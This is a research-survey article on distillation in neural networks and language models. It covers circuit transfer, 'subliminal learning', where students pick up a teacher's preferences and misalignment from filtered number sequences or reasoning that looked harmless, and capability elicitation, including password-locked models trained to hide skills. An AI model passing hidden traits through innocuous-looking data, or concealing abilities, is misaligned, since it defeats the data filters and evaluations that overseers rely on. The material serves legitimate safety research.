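The pairing rule is crude because it compares the accuracy that remains after ablation, not the accuracy lost. Because the teacher starts out more accurate, a student head that barely matters can be paired with a teacher head that matters a lot.

One task was entity tracking, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. The other tested theory of mind by asking what a character in a story believes. In the table, "heads alone" means accuracy with every attention head outside the chosen circuit ablated.

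| Student's training | Entity tracking | Heads alone | Theory of mind | Heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68% | 65% | 55% | 54% |
| Teacher's answers | 75% | 66% | 60% | 55% |
| Teacher's soft targets | 76% | 66% | 61% | 55% |
| Answers and matched heads | 77% | 73% | 64% | 61% |
| Answers and randomly paired heads | 58% | 54% | 49% | 44% |

Head matching beat soft targets by only 1 point on entity tracking and 3 points on theory of mind, though it updated far fewer weights. On entity tracking, soft targets raised the whole student's accuracy by 8 points but the accuracy of the chosen heads alone by only 1. Most of the student's gain from copying outputs therefore depended on something outside those heads.

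The internal measurements support the same conclusion. On entity tracking, the average CKA between paired heads was 0.37 before training, 0.41 after training on the teacher's answers alone, and 0.71 with the added penalty. The last rise is unsurprising because the penalty rewards higher CKA. Two measures that the penalty did not target directly also improved. The share of attention that three of the student's heads gave to the correct object rose from 0.37 before training to 0.44 with answers alone and 0.56 with the penalty. The correlation between paired heads' importance under patching rose from 0.18 to 0.27 with answers alone and 0.55 with the penalty.

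So matching heads transferred part of the teacher's mechanism, while copying its answers transferred little. The internal tests used a student trained on the teacher's answers rather than on its full probabilities (soft targets), which might work somewhat better. Matching heads requires access to the teacher's internals, a known circuit, and a student that already has a weak version of the ability. *OPMD* (2026) presents a later method that chooses which parts of the teacher's intermediate activity to transfer based on how they affect the student's later computation.

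### What a student's circuit is evidence of

A circuit that performs a task well in a student proves that a solution of that form exists, much as Ba and Caruana's students proved that accurate shallow networks exist. The circuit does not show how the teacher works, because a student that adds by the Pizza method could have learned from a teacher that uses the Clock method.

Finding a circuit in a student may still make it more likely that the teacher has a similar one, because some circuits recur across networks. Tigges and colleagues found similar algorithms for indirect object identification in Pythia models of very different sizes, none of which were trained by a teacher. But this is evidence about what language models tend to learn, and a student trained on labels instead of a teacher's outputs could provide it just as well. Even the same type of head can have opposite effects in different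 models. Heads that suppress repeated words lower the correct name's logit in GPT-2, but in Pythia they help by lowering the wrong name's logit.

A matching circuit in the student is better evidence about the teacher if the student started with some of the teacher's weights, but this is due to the copied weights rather than the matching outputs. A missing circuit is weak evidence whether or not weights were copied. Someone who examined only DistilGPT-2 would find no working name-mover heads, although GPT-2 has several. Researchers have to patch or ablate the teacher itself to learn which solution it uses.

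## Transfer that depends on shared starting weights

Some of DistilGPT-2's circuits probably come from layers copied from its teacher. Starting from the teacher's weights can also change what a student learns from the teacher's outputs. In 2025, *Subliminal Learning*, by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, showed that a student could acquire its teacher's preference for owls from lists of numbers the teacher generated.

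### Preferences carried by numbers

The main experiment has four steps:

1. Give a language model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling it that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the remaining replies, without the system prompt, and ask this student about its favourite animal.

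The student learns from hard labels, because it is trained on the numbers the teacher wrote and not on the teacher's probabilities. Cloud and colleagues compared this student with the original model and with a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no system prompt. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students of GPT-4.1 mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the controls. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

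Misalignment, here a tendency to give harmful answers, passed to students in the same way. Removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, did not prevent this. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and Cloud and colleagues kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. A student trained on this reasoning still became misaligned, while the controls did not.

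Neither language models nor Cloud and colleagues could reliably find hints of the trait in the filtered data, though the filter might have missed some. Putting examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them did not reliably reveal the trait either.

The trait also did not transfer to students built on a different model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because both came from the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights. If the numbers had contained generally meaningful references to owls, they should have affected Qwen2.5 too.

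### Digits learned from noise

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a network small enough to analyse. It has ten class logits, one for each handwritten digit, and a few auxiliary logits that don't correspond to any digit. The teacher learns from labelled digits using only the class logits. The student starts from the teacher's initial random weights and learns only to match the teacher's auxiliary logits on images of random noise.

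*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated this with 100 random starts and three auxiliary logits. The students classified an average of 55.3% of test digits correctly, ranging from 26% to 76%, compared with 10% for guessing. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler network, which reached 75.2% when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% when it did not.

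This result is stranger than Hinton's experiment with missing 3s, where the teacher's targets at least included a probability for 3. It happens because the teacher's class logits and auxiliary logits depend on the same hidden layers, so learning digits changes those layers and therefore the auxiliary logits too.

In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) froze one layer of the student at a time to find where it learns. Freezing the first layer cut accuracy from 42.3% to 15.2%, while freezing the output layer cut it only to 38.2%. In a separate test, replacing the output layer's shared starting weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to chance. The student evidently learns to produce hidden-layer activity like the teacher's, and the output weights it started with turn that activity into digit predictions.

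### Why one small step helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about this, and a simple version takes only a few lines. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and D the change that training makes to the teacher's weights. Write f(x; θ) for the network's outputs on input x, and J for the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly, measured at θ₀. If D is small, the teacher's outputs are

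f(x; θ₀ + D) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + JD

The student starts at θ₀ and minimises half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. The gradient there is −JᵀJD, so a gradient step with learning rate η (which sets the size of the step) changes the student's weights by

S = η JᵀJD

The inner product of the two changes is positive if they point in broadly the same direction. Here it is

D · S = η DᵀJᵀJD = η ‖JD‖² ≥ 0

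A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never goes against the teacher's change. This holds for any inputs, and the outputs need not include the ones the teacher was trained on. With cross-entropy instead of squared error, the inner product is η times the variance of the entries of JD under the student's probabilities, which also can't be negative.

This also explains why the student gets better at the teacher's task. If D was a small gradient step on the teacher's loss, it points down the slope of that loss, so a student step with a positive inner product with D lowers the loss too.

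For example, a network with two weights and one output might have D = (0.3, 0.1) and J = (1, −2). The teacher's output then rises by JD = 0.1. With η = 1, the student's step is (0.1, −0.2). Its second weight moves in the direction opposite to the teacher's, but the inner product of the student's step and D is still positive, at 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, which equals (JD)².

A student that starts from different weights has no such guarantee, because the gap between its output and the teacher's no longer equals JD. Suppose it has the same J but its output is 0.5 above the teacher's. Its step is then (−0.5, 1), and the inner product with D is −0.05, so the student gets closer to the teacher's output by moving against the teacher's own change.

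### What the theorem leaves open

The inner product can be zero, or too small to change any answer. If the teacher's training did not affect its outputs on the chosen inputs, JD is zero and the student learns nothing from them. The choice of inputs therefore affects how much transfers. Li and colleagues had a Qwen2.5 teacher that preferred cats respond to different kinds of prompt. Its students chose cats 90.8% of the time when the prompts were random numbers, 63.1% when they were gibberish and 34.3% when they were medical questions. Li and colleagues suggest that random inputs engage more of the directions in which the network can change.

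The theorem also covers only one small student step from θ₀ and a teacher that has stayed close to θ₀. The student's Jacobian changes after the first step, and if D is large, JD no longer describes how the teacher's outputs changed.

Kitkana and Arora compared two gradients over many steps in the digit network, one for matching the auxiliary logits and one for classifying digits. The gradients agreed in direction on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.0075. The student still needed this slight agreement to learn digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed it from each step, the student matched the auxiliary logits just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%.

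Li and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the agreement might last. They split each change in the student into a part that always helps and parts caused by the shifting Jacobian and by the teacher's other training examples. They argue that the remaining parts average out, but this is an assumption they don't prove.

Chauhan and Shah tested larger changes in the teacher by raising its learning rate.

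| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

In the last row, the teacher still classifies digits well but has moved too far from the shared weights for the student to learn from it. Chauhan and Shah argue that the teacher's outputs had not lost information, because the auxiliary logits carried 1.79 bits about the digit, compared with 1.84 bits at a learning rate of 0.0003. But they measured this on real digits, and the student trained on noise, where the outputs may have become less informative. Li and colleagues' comparison of shared and different starting weights is better evidence, because a student's starting weights can't affect how much information its teacher's outputs contain.

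### How a prompt affects the numbers

The theorem does not directly apply to the owl-loving teacher, which had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that covers this case. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's residual stream to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues calculated one by averaging the difference in the model's activity between the prompt with the trait and a neutral prompt.

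Removing this vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Adding it to a model without the prompt produced numbers that passed on the trait. Training on the teacher's numbers also gave the student a similar vector, and undoing the change along that vector removed over half of the trait. Adding a fixed vector has the same effect as changing a layer's biases, so a prompted teacher is roughly like one whose weights have moved slightly, which is closer to the case the theorem describes.

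The vector also helps predict which traits will transfer to students. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on Qwen2.5. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly did not make the model prefer the animal, and students did not acquire the preference either. Students even learned random vectors, which did not correspond to any recognisable trait.

It is still odd that a vector for cats affects numbers. Blank and colleagues think such a vector has side effects that differ from model to model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, think these side effects come from accidental structure in the weights rather than from a link in meaning, such as a cat lover writing more nines because cats have nine lives.

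To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas noise should weaken a meaningful link. This supports their explanation, although noise might also make a model easier to change through fine-tuning.

The two groups disagree about whether a single vector is enough to describe the effect. Hadley and Gultepe found that students of teachers steered with an animal's vector acquired that vector, but students of prompted teachers did not. The disagreement may come partly from how the groups built their vectors. Hadley and Gultepe used the model's activity when it was asked to talk about each animal, while Blank and colleagues used the prompt that gave the teacher its trait. A student could learn the prompt's vector without resembling the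 animal's. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teacher's numbers. They mostly used different models from Blank and colleagues, so a single vector may describe the effect well in some models and poorly in others.

### Which kinds of training work

Most of these students learned through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The rank of the correction limits how many directions it can use. Nief, Fu and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full training, and concluded that transfer requires an adaptive optimiser such as Adam.

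Later results contradict both conditions. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. High-rank students also acquired the trait when large weight changes were penalised or when the training set contained a larger number of distinct examples, but training all the weights required orders of magnitude more data than rank-2 LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, obtained transfer in a small Pythia model by training all its weights with a non-adaptive optimiser.

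Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting the student favours simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's trait may be the simplest way to fit the numbers. Keeping a student close to its original weights therefore does not protect it from acquiring hidden traits.

The effect can also depend on the student's system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt. At one rank, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and in 12.9% with no system prompt. Testing a student without the prompt used in training could easily miss the trait.

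### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues also tested whether starting weights have to match, using versions of Pythia and OLMo that differed in initial random weights, training data, or both. They counted a run as successful if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The gains are medians among successful runs, in percentage points. "Data" means the order of the training text for Pythia and the choice of text for OLMo.

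| What teacher and student share | Pythia, successful runs | Pythia, gain | OLMo, successful runs | OLMo, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Every row had more successes than chance would produce, and preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo. Transfer therefore does not require shared weights, but it was much weaker without them. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's ability to model language.

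Only the first row meets the theorem's condition. The "initial weights" in the table are the random weights the models had before they learned any language. Two models that start from the same initial weights but are trained on the same text in different orders have different weights by the time one teaches the other.

Soft targets gave a different result from numbers. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text and learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Preferences again passed between different models, but pairs of the same model had no consistent advantage. This makes sense if the soft targets include raised probabilities for animal names, which any student can learn from directly.

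Tang and colleagues limited the soft targets to the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and excluded animal names. Transfer fell sharply, but some remained when teacher and student were the same model. Almost none remained when a Pythia model with 160 million parameters taught one with 410 million. Other tokens related to animals may explain some of the remaining transfer, but the contrast suggests that soft targets carry one signal that many models can use and another that mostly works within the same model.

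Related experiments have transferred preferences between model families through filtered ordinary text. Feng and colleagues say their results are consistent with this text keeping subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models can often spot. They also found weak transfer between different base models in subliminal learning itself.

The transfer of a skill, like that of a preference, can depend on the teacher and student sharing a base model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen3.6 teacher that was good at counting letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student with the same base model became better at counting letters after training on those answers. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, reached 9.5% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so it could learn the task.

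### Why shared weights did not raise agreement

Stanton and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their ResNet-20 student started either from new random weights or from the teacher's initial weights. Averaged over ten runs, the student agreed with its teacher on 77.2% of test images with new weights and 77.1% with shared ones. The KL divergence was also almost the same, at 0.836 and 0.838. CKA rose slightly at all three measured depths, for example from 0.939 to 0.951 at the first, but each rise was smaller than the usual variation between runs.

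These results are compatible with subliminal learning because the two experiments measure different things. Stanton and colleagues trained students on the teacher's class probabilities for photographs, then measured how well they agreed with the teacher about the same classes on new photographs. Both students could learn this directly, whatever their starting weights. Subliminal learning experiments measure a trait that does not appear in the training targets, such as a favourite animal, so the student has to learn it indirectly, through the weights.

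Agreement is also too coarse to detect a narrow trait. If owls are relevant to one question in a thousand, a student that perfectly copies its teacher's preference for owls will agree with the teacher on at most 0.1% more questions. Agreement varied by more than that between runs in Stanton and colleagues' experiment.

The experiments also differed in how far the teacher's weights were from the student's starting weights. Stanton and colleagues' teacher had trained at length from random weights, so its final weights were probably far from its initial ones. Only students that started much closer to those final weights matched it almost perfectly. An owl-loving language model either has the same weights the student starts with, plus a prompt, or has moved away from them only through fine-tuning. The digit network is somewhere in between, because it starts from random weights but trains only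 briefly. Chauhan and Shah found that transfer disappeared once the teacher had moved too far.

### Targets that only some students can read

When two students with the same architecture train on the same targets, one can therefore learn to recognise digits while the other learns nothing about them, because their starting weights differ. So a student's competence can't come from the targets alone.

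The second student still receives the information. Someone who knew the teacher's starting weights could in principle use its outputs to estimate how those weights had changed, much as a linear student can recover memorised facts by solving for its teacher's weights. If the starting weights are unknown, many different changes are compatible with the outputs.

Even a model that shares the teacher's starting weights must be trained to produce the teacher's outputs, so that its weights change, rather than just read them as text. Cloud and colleagues could not reliably reveal the trait by putting the teacher's data in a prompt, although training on such data did transfer it.

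Measures of the information in a soft target, such as the number of bits or of comparisons between classes, don't account for this dependence on the student. A raised probability for "owl" is useful to almost any language model, but a slight change in the probabilities of three-digit numbers may be useful mainly to a copy of the model that produced it. Someone using a student to look for hidden traits in a teacher would therefore be more likely to find them if both had the same base model.

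## Skills acquired from the teacher or already present in the student

Unlike most image classifiers, a language model has usually finished pretraining before it becomes a student. It already writes fluently, holds many facts and can solve some of the problems its teacher solves. If it improves with the teacher's training, it may have learned a new skill or only begun to use one it already had.

The targets usually differ too. Companies that sell access to a language model often withhold its probabilities, so the student learns from text the teacher generated, which is a sequence of hard labels.

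### What would count as a new skill

A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, including correct answers to problems it has no skill at solving. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore consider what a model can produce within a realistic number of attempts. Training elicits a skill if it makes answers the model could already produce within that limit more reliable, while a student acquires a skill if training brings new answers within the limit. Training on a teacher's text can do either, depending on what the text contains.

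If a student solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A student that solves a problem with probability p = 0.01 on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises p to 0.9 would look like a dramatic gain on an ordinary test, even though the student could already produce the answer. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, call a model's average success rate on one attempt accuracy, and its average success rate when it is allowed many attempts capability.

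Repeated sampling can overstate or understate what a model can do. Many competition problems have a whole-number answer from 0 to 999, which random guessing would hit at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Conversely, 256 failures show only that p, the chance of success on a single attempt, is probably below 1.2%.

The amount of training data a student needs can also help show whether it learned a skill from the teacher, since it should need less data to bring out a skill it already has than to learn a new one. Its results on tasks unlike the training text can show whether it learned more than the text's style.

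### Copying a chatbot's style

In 2023, several groups reported that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers performed nearly as well as ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained students with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of these answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

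The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model before imitation training also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. When asked again, ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, on which ChatGPT scored 31.

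| Training text | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model gets its capabilities mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly trains it to extract knowledge it already contains. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) supports a similar conclusion with controlled experiments in which fine-tuning altered existing capabilities only slightly.

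The last row of the table is consistent with this view. The targeted text held only 6,000 questions and answers, which can't have covered many of the facts in the test. It did show the student how to answer in a few words, which helps because the test counts only exact matches. The same scoring may exaggerate the damage in the middle row, because a wordy answer can be right without matching exactly.

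### Reasoning learned from text alone

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. R1 acquired much of this ability through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a reward. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, and gave these students no reinforcement learning. The table shows some of the scores in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). AIME is a hard American school mathematics competition, MATH is a broader set of competition problems, GPQA tests graduate-level science and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

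| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

R1 itself scored 79.8% on AIME. The students had clearly learned more than R1's style, since imitating style alone would not have solved these problems. Their gains were uneven. The smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics but did much worse than it at science and programming. These results don't contradict the 2023 study, which found that a student improves on tasks its training text covers well.

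DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, for more than 10,000 steps. The model reached 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, far below the distilled student of the same size. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1, which generated the text the student learned from. Earlier attempts at reinforcement learning with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that even a small number of distilled examples could beat reinforcement learning on the same base model.

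### Text compared with full probabilities

Since DeepSeek's students learned from text, soft targets are not necessary for passing on a skill. This does less damage to Hinton's account than one might think, because sampled text carries the teacher's probabilities in a noisy form. As with the blurry dogs and cats, hard labels drawn from the right probabilities push the student the same way on average as soft targets at a temperature of 1, only with more variance. (This fails if the teacher always writes its most likely token, or if developers discard its wrong answers.)

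Written reasoning also gives the student far more information than the final answer alone. An AIME answer carries at most 10 bits, while a solution thousands of tokens long supplies a target at every step.

Developers who have access to the teacher's probabilities increasingly use on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student wrote. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) cites evidence that this is faster and more effective than training on the teacher's text. The comparison often changes both who wrote the text and whether the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, so it can't show how much the probabilities contribute. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a finding that on-policy distillation works only if the two models reason in compatible ways and the teacher can do things the student can't.

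In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied what the teacher's probabilities add on mathematics problems. Their student had 1.7 billion parameters and their teacher had 4 billion. The two models' most likely next tokens differed at only 14% of positions, and at about 63% of those, the teacher's top token was the student's second or third. The researchers then kept the student's weights fixed and replaced its token with the teacher's at some of the positions where the models differed, as the student generated its answer.

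| Average replacements per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4% |
| 4, where the teacher found the student's token least plausible | 38.4% |
| About 25, where the probabilities differed most | about 54% |
| About 408, nearly all disagreements | 74.5% |
| Teacher alone | 76.9% |

The 74.5% figure is weak evidence of what the student can do, because a model that takes the teacher's token at nearly every disagreement writes almost what the teacher would. The four replacements are better evidence, since they changed only about one token in 400 and raised accuracy by 10 points. The student could evidently carry out many solutions once a few tokens had been chosen for it.

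Training the student on the teacher's probabilities removed about 35% of the original disagreements and created new ones equal to 13% of the original number. Across several pairs of models, higher agreement did not consistently come with higher accuracy, much as with image classifiers.

### Looking for the skill in the untrained student

Results from repeated sampling differ between students. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student with the Qwen model it started from. The student solved more problems at every number of attempts tested, up to 256, which suggests that it acquired skills from the teacher.

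To find out why, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues trained their own student on a teacher's answers, but only to questions that the student could sometimes solve before training. Its accuracy rose but its capability did not, while DeepSeek's student improved on both. They conclude that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve only when it brings new knowledge, and that new patterns of reasoning are not enough. But they inferred the new knowledge from the size of DeepSeek's dataset rather than measuring it. The two students' questions differed in difficulty, and probably in number, so practice on harder problems could also explain the result.

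Another of their experiments used no outside teacher. A model trained on its own correct answers improved only from 62.6% to 63.4% on new problems. The same model trained on answers from a copy of itself that had undergone reinforcement learning reached 74.2%, about as good as the copy. The copy's answers therefore contained something useful that the model's own correct answers lacked, although it came only from training with a reward. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do or only makes it more reliable; *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites studies on both sides.

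In other cases, training seems mostly to elicit skills the student already had. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 samples from R1, which raised its AIME score from 16.7% to 56.7%. On OlympiadBench, fine-tuning helped about as much as giving the original model 2 to 16 tries at each problem and counting any correct answer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved under 10% of these problems even with eight tries, and it gained little from training. These results suggest that students improved mostly on problems they could already sometimes solve, though similar totals don't prove that the trained and original models solved the same problems.

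The improvement also had limits. On school mathematics questions in several languages, the Qwen student's score fell from 42.3% to 33.7%.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) tests how much a weaker model improves when it asks a stronger one yes-or-no questions and then revises its response. With ten answers or fewer, the weaker model closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, so on the easier tests the weaker model must often have been close to a good response already.

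### Wrong answers and shuffled steps

Damaging parts of a teacher's text can also show which parts matter. Li, Cao and colleagues took 4,618 correct reasoning traces from QwQ, another reasoning model, altered them in various ways and trained a fresh copy of the 32-billion-parameter student on each version. The table gives each copy's average accuracy on four mathematics tests, and how much of the gain from training on intact traces it retained.

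| Training text | Accuracy | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | – |
| Intact traces | 66.3% | 100% |
| Traces that reach wrong answers | 63.1% | 73% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% | 64% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% | 72% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% | 25% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 16% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% | Below the untrained student |

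(The paper gives the untrained student's average as 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and that its content has minimal impact. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Training on traces with wrong answers reduced the student's gain by more than a quarter, and randomizing every digit in the traces reduced its accuracy to 2.7%. A trace with a wrong final answer may also contain many correct steps.

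A student can't learn arithmetic from text in which most digits are random. The student trained on traces with 70% of the digits corrupted must already have been able to do arithmetic and must have taken something else from the traces, probably when to check a result, abandon an approach or try another. The experiment therefore supports the view that training elicited the student's existing arithmetic, but it leaves open whether the student acquired the skill of deciding when to take these steps or already had that too.

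As with shuffled soft targets, the comparison probably overstates the importance of order, because the student also learns a wrong order from the shuffled traces. Over 92% of its answers began with a word such as "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

Longer reasoning did matter. Training on short worked solutions instead lowered the student's average on the same four tests to 43.8%.

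### Small students of strong reasoners

Small students can have trouble learning from such text. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), Li, Yue and colleagues trained students of various sizes on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They varied the length of the reasoning in one experiment and the size of the teacher (3 or 72 billion parameters) in another. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests.

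| Qwen student | Short reasoning | Long reasoning | Small teacher | Large teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Training on long solutions instead of short ones lowered the scores of the three smallest students and raised the largest student's score by almost 14 points. The teacher's size had a weaker effect, which nearly vanished for the student with 3 billion parameters. That student scored 45.9 when trained on one long solution for every four short ones, higher than with either kind alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, still advises developers to choose a teacher to suit the student.

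Small size alone doesn't prevent a model from learning to reason at length. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned from R1's long reasoning and beat GPT-4o at mathematics. But it had over 100 times as many training samples as the students Li, Yue and colleagues tested, and it started from a model specialised in mathematics. In their tests, a specialised student of the same size had less trouble with long reasoning than a general one, and they suspect that small students often lack the necessary knowledge of the subject. If so, what a student learns from a trace depends partly on what it could already do, even when the trace teaches it something new.

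### Does a skill learned from little data have to be old?

Results like these encourage a general argument:

1. A student gained a skill from very little training data.
2. So little data can't contain enough information to specify the skill.
3. The rest of the information must therefore have been in the student already.

There is good evidence that a model needs little training data to show skills it already has. Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide skills unless given a password, and found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to restore them. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. But the argument depends on the converse, that any skill a model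 learns from little data was already present.

How small the training set seems depends on whether one counts examples or tokens. If the 4,618 traces were about as long as the trained student's own answers to the easier problems, roughly 4,000 tokens each, they contained about 18 million tokens.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a better measure than the number of examples. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L the finished model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length is

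EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Suppose two students start with a loss of 5 bits per example and end at 1. The first gets there after one example, so its excess is 4 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, so its excess is about 2,000 bits. The two look identical on tests before and after training, but the second had much more to learn from the data. *Bits That Count* applied this measure to several families of language models and found that eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level.

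A student may also learn the format of the answers before it learns the skill, so an early drop in loss can be misleading. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

A single example can remove a lot of uncertainty. If a student considers 1,024 rules equally likely and an example fits only one of them, the example removes 10 bits, even if its label is just yes or no. This can't happen routinely, because a yes rules out 1,023 rules only if they all predicted no, and the student would then have given that yes a 1 in 1,024 chance. On average, a yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit. A few examples can pick out a rule that the student already considers plausible, but they can't specify a complicated one from scratch. The second step of the argument is therefore roughly right if "little data" means little information.

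The third step is weaker, because the student may already have had the parts of the skill but not the skill itself. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and a student gets each step right 60% of the time. It solves the whole problem about four times in 100,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. Now suppose a few traces teach it to check its work, which raises its success on each step to 98%. It then solves the problem two times in three. Judged by repeated sampling, the student acquired a skill, but judged by how little data it needed, training elicited one. Both descriptions fit the facts, so anyone who reports that a skill "was already there" needs to specify which criterion they are using.

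Controls can at least show whether a model learns a behaviour unusually quickly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training a random fraction of a model's parameters for 100 steps and dividing the resulting score by the score from training all of them. Repeating this with models of similar size that are thought to lack the behaviour gives a baseline. If those models learn it just as easily, ease of learning is not evidence that the first model already had it.

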